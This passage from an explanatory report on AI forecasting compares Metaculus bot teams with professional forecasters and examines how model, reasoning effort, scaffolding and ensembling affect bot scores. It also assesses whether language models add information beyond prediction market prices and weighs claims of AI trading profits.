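Two entries are converted from other figures. Metaculus gives a one-sided p-value of 0.247 for spring 2026, which is about 0.49 two-sided. The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value, assuming about 100 shared questions.

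To see how large these scores are, suppose the true chance is always 70% and the Pros always forecast 70%. Bots that always forecast 39% would average about −20, the result for April–June 2025. Bots that always forecast 62% would average about −1.25, and bots that always forecast 67% about −0.26.

The bots seemed to fall further behind during the first four seasons, though the intervals are wide enough that the gap may not have changed. Metaculus suggests two reasons why the gap might have grown. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and the multiple-choice and numeric questions added in 2025 were hard for bots. The Pros also had time to practise as a team.

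Some evidence suggests the bots were improving even then. Metaculus kept entering a simple bot based on GPT-4o, which finished 4th in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. The bot's prompt and search tool changed slightly, but its fall mostly suggests its competitors got better. Rank is a rough measure, though, because it also depends on how many bots enter and when they join.

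The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be chance. It covers all three types of question:

| Type of question | Bot team's score, April–June 2025 | Bot team's score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The spring figure for multiple choice comes from only nine questions, and Metaculus warns against relying on any of these breakdowns. Bots can gain an unfair advantage on numeric questions. If the answer must be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers, which inflates its score. People have to draw their forecasts by hand on a screen, so they can't easily do the same. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

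### Why the 2026 results are inconclusive

The Pros were slightly ahead in both 2026 seasons, but neither lead is evidence that they were better. The interval for each lead includes zero, and the summer lead is only about a tenth of its standard error.

The teams may still have differed in accuracy. The spring interval allows a Pro lead of almost five points, which in the 70% example would mean that the bots forecast 55%. The summer score is closer to zero but less precise. Judging by the intervals, this is because scores on individual questions varied more, with a standard deviation of about 32 points compared with 18 in spring. If the true gap was the same in both seasons, pooling them gives a score of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. Wilson finds no significant change from spring to summer (p = 0.784).

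If the Pros' true lead were 1.25 points and scores varied as they did in spring, a longer test would need about 1,650 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and developers would have replaced the bots many times by then.

In the spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. But the bots' wins tended to be larger, and counting wins is a poor way to judge forecasts. If an event has a 20% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 10% beats one who says 20% four times out of five, but scores 4.4 points lower on average because of the large penalty when the event happens. The 64% could therefore mean that the Pros were better on most questions, or only that they gave more extreme probabilities.

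### Individual rankings

Individual Pros have done better against individual bots than the team results suggest. For April–June 2025, Metaculus also ranked Pros and bots individually on the questions they shared, and all ten Pros finished above every bot. Nine of the ten did so in spring 2026. In summer, Wilson found that Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

The next table shows part of the spring ranking, which is based on total scores.

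| Rank | Forecaster | Average peer score | 95% confidence interval | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pro A | 25.3 | 18.9 to 31.7 | 99 |
| 9 | Pro I | 20.6 | 13.6 to 27.6 | 98 |
| 10 | GreeneiBot2 | 20.5 | 14.4 to 26.5 | 94 |
| 11 | Preseen-Atlas | 19.3 | 10.2 to 28.4 | 97 |
| 12 | Pro J | 18.6 | 10.5 to 26.6 | 99 |
| 15 | Preseen-Chestnut | 23.2 | 11.2 to 35.1 | 71 |

The intervals overlap so much that the exact order means little. Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average of the 20 forecasters Metaculus lists, but finished 15th because it answered only 71 questions. Its interval is wide, so it may have been lucky on those questions.

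Nearly every Pro beat every bot, yet the two teams finished close together, likely because the Pros had already shared their information. Each Pro could read the other nine forecasts before settling on a number, so taking the median of all ten probably added little. The bots worked separately, and combining their forecasts removed more of their individual errors. Against the Pro team, the top bot alone scored −4.51 and the team of ten bots scored −1.25. The individual ranking therefore compares bots working alone with Pros who could each see nine other experts' forecasts.

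### The Metaculus Cups

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, but bots cannot win prizes. Each Cup runs for a season and has about fifty questions, such as who would win an election in Nepal. Most of the human entrants are members of the public rather than selected forecasters. On its main site, Metaculus eventually shows participants the crowd's combined forecast, so Cup entrants may be able to copy it.

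*AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results for Metaculus's own simple bots:

| Cup | Bot's model | Rank among all entrants | Rank among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bot finished in the top 3% of 1,130 entrants, but most of them answered too few questions to compete. Everyone who beat it had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and among forecasters who answered that many, it ranked below the median in all three Cups.

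More elaborate systems did better. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus users then put a bot's chance of winning the summer Cup at 15%. On 20 August, with that Cup still running, a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who reported those standings and works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

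Luck strongly affects the rankings when a tournament has only about fifty questions. Partway through the summer Cup, Astral Codex Ten found that two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, while Preseen-Chestnut had dropped from the top ten to 40th. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

### Model and reasoning effort

Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own in spring 2026, and they provide the best evidence on why some bots beat others. They all used the same prompt and mostly the same news service, AskNews, so differences between them come mainly from the model. The next table shows their peer scores, calculated only against one another.

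| Model | Average peer score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning effort | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2, standard | 6.5 | 3.7 to 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | 6.2 | 2.9 to 9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, standard | 4.6 | 1.3 to 7.8 |

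No model was clearly the best. OpenAI's o3 had been well ahead of the other models in the April–June 2025 tournament, and a year later it was still about level with newer ones. The prompt may also suit some models better than others.

Metaculus tested reasoning effort by running two versions of each of eight models, one of which could reason for longer. That version scored higher in all eight pairs. If effort made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, though the pairs were not fully independent because they answered the same questions. The gain was largest for GPT-5.1, at 6.8 points, equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the true outcome from 60% to 64%. It was only two to three points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

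Results were less consistent in the earlier April–June 2025 tournament. Metaculus reported that more reasoning helped o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but that o3 did worse with high reasoning effort than without it.

### Scaffolding

The software around a model, which developers call its *scaffolding*, seemed to matter little at first. In each of the first four seasons, one of Metaculus's simple bots finished in the top six, and in early 2025 one of them won. But the company Mantic came third that season with o3-mini, a cheaper and weaker model than o1. Wilson and Bash took this as a sign that scaffolding could have an important effect.

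The simple bots have since fallen behind. The best of them came 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus's survey used a leading model, so most bots no longer gained an advantage from the model alone.

*AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good scaffolding improves a bot's score as much as nine months of progress in models. In autumn 2025, the top five bots beat a simple bot with a comparable model by 5 to 11 points per question, while leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the gain by that rate gives about 6 to 12 months. The estimate is probably too high for a typical good bot, because the top five were chosen for their scores and were probably lucky as well as good. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the scaffolding helped.

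Scaffolding also helps explain why AI trails people by more on FutureEval's model leaderboard than in the tournaments. The leaderboard uses only simple bots, and in May 2026 the best of them trailed the Pros by about 16 points. If the trend continued in a straight line, these bots would catch up around June 2027, a year after a team of ten developers' bots came close.

### Combining bots

In spring 2026, averaging the forecasts of several good bots worked better than using the top bot alone. Teams of two to ten scored around −2 against the Pros, compared with −4.51 for the top bot. The four-bot team scored highest, though Metaculus could not distinguish its score from those of the other small teams. Above ten, adding lower-ranked bots made the forecasts worse. This harm was clearer in summer, when Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

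These teams consisted of the highest-ranked bots, so the test doesn't show which bots work best together. A lower-scoring bot might improve a team if its errors differ from the others'. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source entry in spring, included xAI's Grok for this reason.

### What the surveys can and cannot show

Metaculus's surveys of bot makers produce only correlations, because developers choose their own methods. The strongest correlation in spring 2026 was 0.42, for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. GPT-5.4 may forecast better than other models, but developers could also change models during the season, so those using it may have been those who kept improving their bots in other ways.

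Chance is another explanation. Four of the 33 features Metaculus tested had a p-value below 0.05 before correction, and about 1.7 would be expected to even if none mattered.

Comparing two seasons shows how unstable these correlations are:

| Feature | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Limiting extreme forecasts | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
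| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Testing against the Metaculus crowd's forecasts | −0.32 (prize winners only) | +0.17 |
| Hours spent on development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

Differences in method may explain part of the gap. The autumn analysis used total scores, which also reward bots for answering more questions, while the spring one used average scores and left out bots with fewer than 100 questions. Three of the autumn figures cover only prize winners, who had to answer the survey to receive their money. Still, three correlations of at least 0.38 shrank by more than half and a fourth changed sign, so developers had little reason to expect that copying the autumn winners would help as much in spring.

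In spring, the number of people on a developer's team had almost no correlation with the bot's score (0.02), and seven of the top ten bots came from hobbyists. Averaging several forecasts had a correlation of −0.19 with the score, even though combining good bots into a team improved results. Most developers probably averaged already, which would leave few bots that didn't for comparison.

A single feature can also perform differently in development and in live use. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a GPT-4.1 prompt that Metaculus optimised to match the crowd's forecasts. It beat the original prompt in development, but in the autumn 2025 tournament it averaged 2.76 points per question, while the original averaged 4.71. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh among Metaculus's 65 bots, ahead of several newer models.

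## What a model adds to a market price

Some of the bots in Metaculus's tournaments look up market prices before they forecast, so they can score well without any judgement of their own. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Traders who follow the news move the price, so it reflects much of the event's current state. When a team leads the coin-toss series 3–1, a sensible market prices a contract on that team winning the series at 87.5 cents. A model that isn't given the series score but repeats this price has an expected Brier score of 0.109, the same as a forecaster who knows the series score.

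### How accurate prices are

Copying a market price works only if the price is accurate. In a 2026 *PNAS* study, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues tested this accuracy on about a million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus (which combines its users' forecasts rather than running a market). Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their main finding, that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time.

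Prices were less reliable on some subjects. The Hebrew article *Tel Aviv University study* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports that they were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) argues that even well-calibrated prices can contain little information.

Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) cites an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that elections in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin that year had produced results that prediction markets had priced as unlikely. A few such results are weak evidence that the prices were inaccurate, because favourites priced at 90 cents should lose one time in ten.

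About 3% of traders seem to supply most of the market price's accuracy, according to research described in Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026). A model that tries to improve on the price is competing with those traders, not with the average trader.

### Copying the price

Paleka and colleagues argue that some comparisons between models and people are circular because the model can copy the human forecast. In May 2023, for example, people on Manifold began betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that found this market, through search or in its training text, could match the human forecast by repeating it.

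Human forecasters can copy market prices too. ForecastBench's superforecasters saw the market price with each market question, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose giving models the price openly and measuring how much they improve on it.

Dominus made this comparison for ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard as of 11 August 2026 and calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price on every market question. The next table uses the Brier Index, where higher is better.

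| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Median of ForecastBench's own runs, given the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the market price in the prompt. The typical model in ForecastBench's own runs would have done better by repeating that price than by adjusting it.

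Dominus also ran a significance test on 527 forecasters with at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. The test used the price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters saw in their prompts. The due-date price was ten days newer, and its Brier score was 0.008 better. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no worse than the price they saw.

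Two forecasters beat the due-date price when tested individually. Cassi's Brier score was better by 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the superforecasters' by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Dominus considers individual tests fair because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That argument is good for the superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose as its benchmark in 2024, but weaker for Cassi, because the Institute singled out Cassi's system for its high score on largely the same questions.

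### A test for added information

A model that is less accurate than the market price can still improve a forecast based on that price. Suppose an event starts at even odds. Traders have evidence that raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and a model has separate evidence that would raise them to 2 to 1, or 67%. Combining the evidence gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. But if the model reached 67% by reading the price and moving it toward 50%, it added no evidence, and the forecast should stay at 75%.

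To tell these cases apart, a tester can fit the outcomes of many questions to both forecasts at once:

**log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price + *c* × log-odds of the model's forecast**

Software finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that give the best logarithmic score, then fits the outcomes again using only the price. The difference between the two scores, divided by the number of questions, is the *gain in log-likelihood*, which measures how much information the model adds to the price. It is measured in *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

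Suppose the price is 60% and the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who knows the true chance gains, on average,

0.7 × ln(0.70 / 0.60) + 0.3 × ln(0.30 / 0.40) = 0.108 − 0.086 = 0.022 nats

If the price is still 60%, knowing that the true chance is 62% would be worth only about 0.001 nats, while knowing that it is 80% would be worth 0.092 nats.

A model can pass this test without knowing any news. If a market assigns a 30% probability to conflicts that happen 20% of the time, a model that corrects the error gains an average of 0.026 nats per question. The model is adding real information about traders' habits, but not about the current state of any conflict.

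The fit also improves a little by chance, even if the model's forecasts are worthless. With *N* questions, the average gain from chance is about 1/(2*N*) nats, or 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.010 for 50. Testers have to subtract this gain, or small tests will make worthless forecasts look informative.

### Near-zero gains on ForecastBench

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) applied the test to 370,972 model forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Their average gain was 0.0046 nats before the correction for chance and 0.0012 after it. The corrected gain is about as much as a forecaster would get from knowing that a 60% price should be 62%.

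Newer models added no more to the market price than older ones did. The estimated trend was slightly negative, but recent rounds had only 40 to 100 resolved questions each, compared with about 250 in earlier rounds, so this is weak evidence that models are getting worse.

Giving a model the market price made its forecasts more accurate but did not increase the information they added to that price. In matched runs of 17 models, the price improved every model's Brier score, typically by 0.033, while the average information added stayed between 0.001 and 0.003 nats.

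Vaticinus Research also shows that subtracting the market's Brier score from each model's score cannot measure the information a model adds. If all models answer the same questions, this subtracts the same number from every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the July 2024 round, the market scored 0.069 and the best of 130 model set-ups scored 0.100. Fourteen of the top fifteen set-ups had received the price, and the leader, a version of GPT-4o, added no information to it.

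Individual superforecasters in the same round added about 0.09 nats on average, roughly 75 times as much as the models. That ratio is much less certain than the result for the models because it comes from one round, in which each superforecaster answered only about 28 of the resolved market questions. When Vaticinus Research scored both groups on the same 56 questions, the difference was 0.087 nats, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

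Some of the superforecasters' advantage probably came from newer information. On those 56 questions, Vaticinus Research reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market and 0.087 for the superforecasters' median. Dominus reports 0.100 and 0.083 on nearly the same questions. The superforecasters' scores are close, so the market's two scores most likely differ because Vaticinus Research used the older price from the prompts and Dominus used the price from the due date. If so, more than half of the superforecasters' lead disappears when the market price also reflects the latest news. People who had read ten more days of news could improve on the old price without better judgement, but a model without search could not.

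The near-zero result for models has the same limitation. ForecastBench's own runs did not search the web, though some included news articles. A model that knows less about the present than traders do is unlikely to improve on their price. Systems entered by outside teams, some of which searched the web, added 0.0040 nats on average. That was significantly more than the 0.0012 for ForecastBench's own runs (p = 0.04), but the gain fell to about zero without the best round.

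Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, so it could benefit commercially from the conclusion that an ordinary model adds nothing to a market price but that research might. The company discloses that it develops these systems, and it presents the benefit of research only as a hypothesis. It used public data and released its code, so others can check the calculations. Dominus's analysis also suggests that ordinary models add nothing, but it uses the same benchmark, so it isn't independent confirmation.

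### Systems that search

Alur and colleagues also compared their system with the market in their live test. On the 64 markets that had closed, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111. The system could not copy the prices because it had no access to them. There were too few markets to tell whether the system or the market was more accurate.

A larger backtest, on 322 heavily traded markets that resolved in April and May 2025, gave a different result. The system made forecasts on five dates in each market, for 1,610 in total. The market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, where lower is better. But a mixture with about two thirds of the weight on the price and one third on the system scored 0.106, better than either alone.

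The algebra of the Brier score shows how a less accurate forecaster can help. If the model gets weight *w* and the market gets the rest,

**mixture's score = *w* × model's score + (1 − *w*) × market's score − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D***

Here *D* is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. Giving the model some weight improves on the market price whenever the model's score is worse than the market's by less than *D*. If the model copies the price, *D* is zero and combining the two changes nothing. The published scores imply that *D* was about 0.043 in the backtest, so the system typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. Its disagreements with the market contained useful information, because its score was only 0.015 worse than the market's, which is less than *D*.

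This is better evidence of added information than the 64 live markets provide, but leakage could have contributed to the result. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. On ForecastBench questions, removing every forecast their detector flagged barely changed the score. The confidence interval for the system's weight in the mixture ran from 12% to 47%, and it may be too narrow if it treats the five forecasts on each market as independent.

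On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the best mixture of the system's forecast and the market price gave the system's forecast 87% of the weight. But this version of the system appears to have received the price already, so the result doesn't support Alur and colleagues' conclusion that the price added no further information. Adding the price to the system's prompt had improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075.

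*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes *Prophet Arena*, a live benchmark that gives every model the same news reports, latest market prices and trading volumes. The models forecast each event several times before it resolves. Because they all receive the price, the benchmark tests whether they depart from it at the right times. The first results covered 72,136 contracts on 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025, or about 53 contracts per event. Many of these contracts depend on one another, such as those on each team's chances in a league.

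Yang and colleagues report "promising market returns" from betting on the models' forecasts. They also found that the forecasts adjusted to new information more slowly than market prices did as an event neared its end. A model can pick profitable trades even if its probabilities are poor, as long as it identifies contracts that are priced too low. For example, a trader who pays 60 cents for a contract with a 70% chance of paying $1 makes 10 cents on average before fees, and would have made the same purchase with a forecast of 65% or 95%.

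Cassi's system has the strongest results from 2026. If its lead of 0.022 over the due-date price is real, mixing its forecasts with the price must give a more accurate forecast than the price alone, since the formula guarantees this for any forecaster more accurate than the market. The *Financial Times* published a less informative test in July, in which an AI system matched the market's accuracy on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, which Dominus cites, the system stated that it relied on market trackers, so its score may largely reflect the market's accuracy.

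### Claims of trading profits

Profit seems to be direct evidence that a system's forecasts contain information the price doesn't reflect. In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that two companies claimed such profits. The founder of Preseen told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a *market-neutral* portfolio, one designed not to depend on whether the whole market rises or falls. It also claimed to have beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believed both companies but noted that the stock-market result could be luck.

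Preseen claims to have multiplied its money by about 57,000. A trader who always buys at fair prices has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, whatever the strategy. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if Preseen had been chosen in advance, but it wasn't, and traders who lose $35 are rarely written about. If each of the 1.72 million accounts in the Polymarket study had tried the riskiest possible strategy, about 30 could have succeeded by luck. Few people trade like that, so the number of lucky winners would be far smaller. Preseen's bots have also done well in Metaculus tournaments, including first place in one on finance, which makes skill more plausible.

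The claimed stock-market return would be easier to achieve by chance. If the yearly returns of unskilled market-neutral portfolios averaged zero with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about one in nine would gain 25% or more in a year. If ten companies each ran such a portfolio, at least one would probably have a similar result to report.

Even a profit earned through skill doesn't show that a system generally forecasts better than the market. A trader can skip every question where the price looks right, whereas ForecastBench scores a forecaster on every question. Alexander suggests that AI systems profit partly because they are fast and can check hundreds of markets a week, including small ones where a person would spend hours to earn little. Such a system makes money by using current information before the price reflects it, and doesn't need to be especially good at predicting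 what happens next.

Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the result. He told Alexander that the easy money on Kalshi was limited, that his AI had already taken it, and that rival systems had begun competing for what was left.
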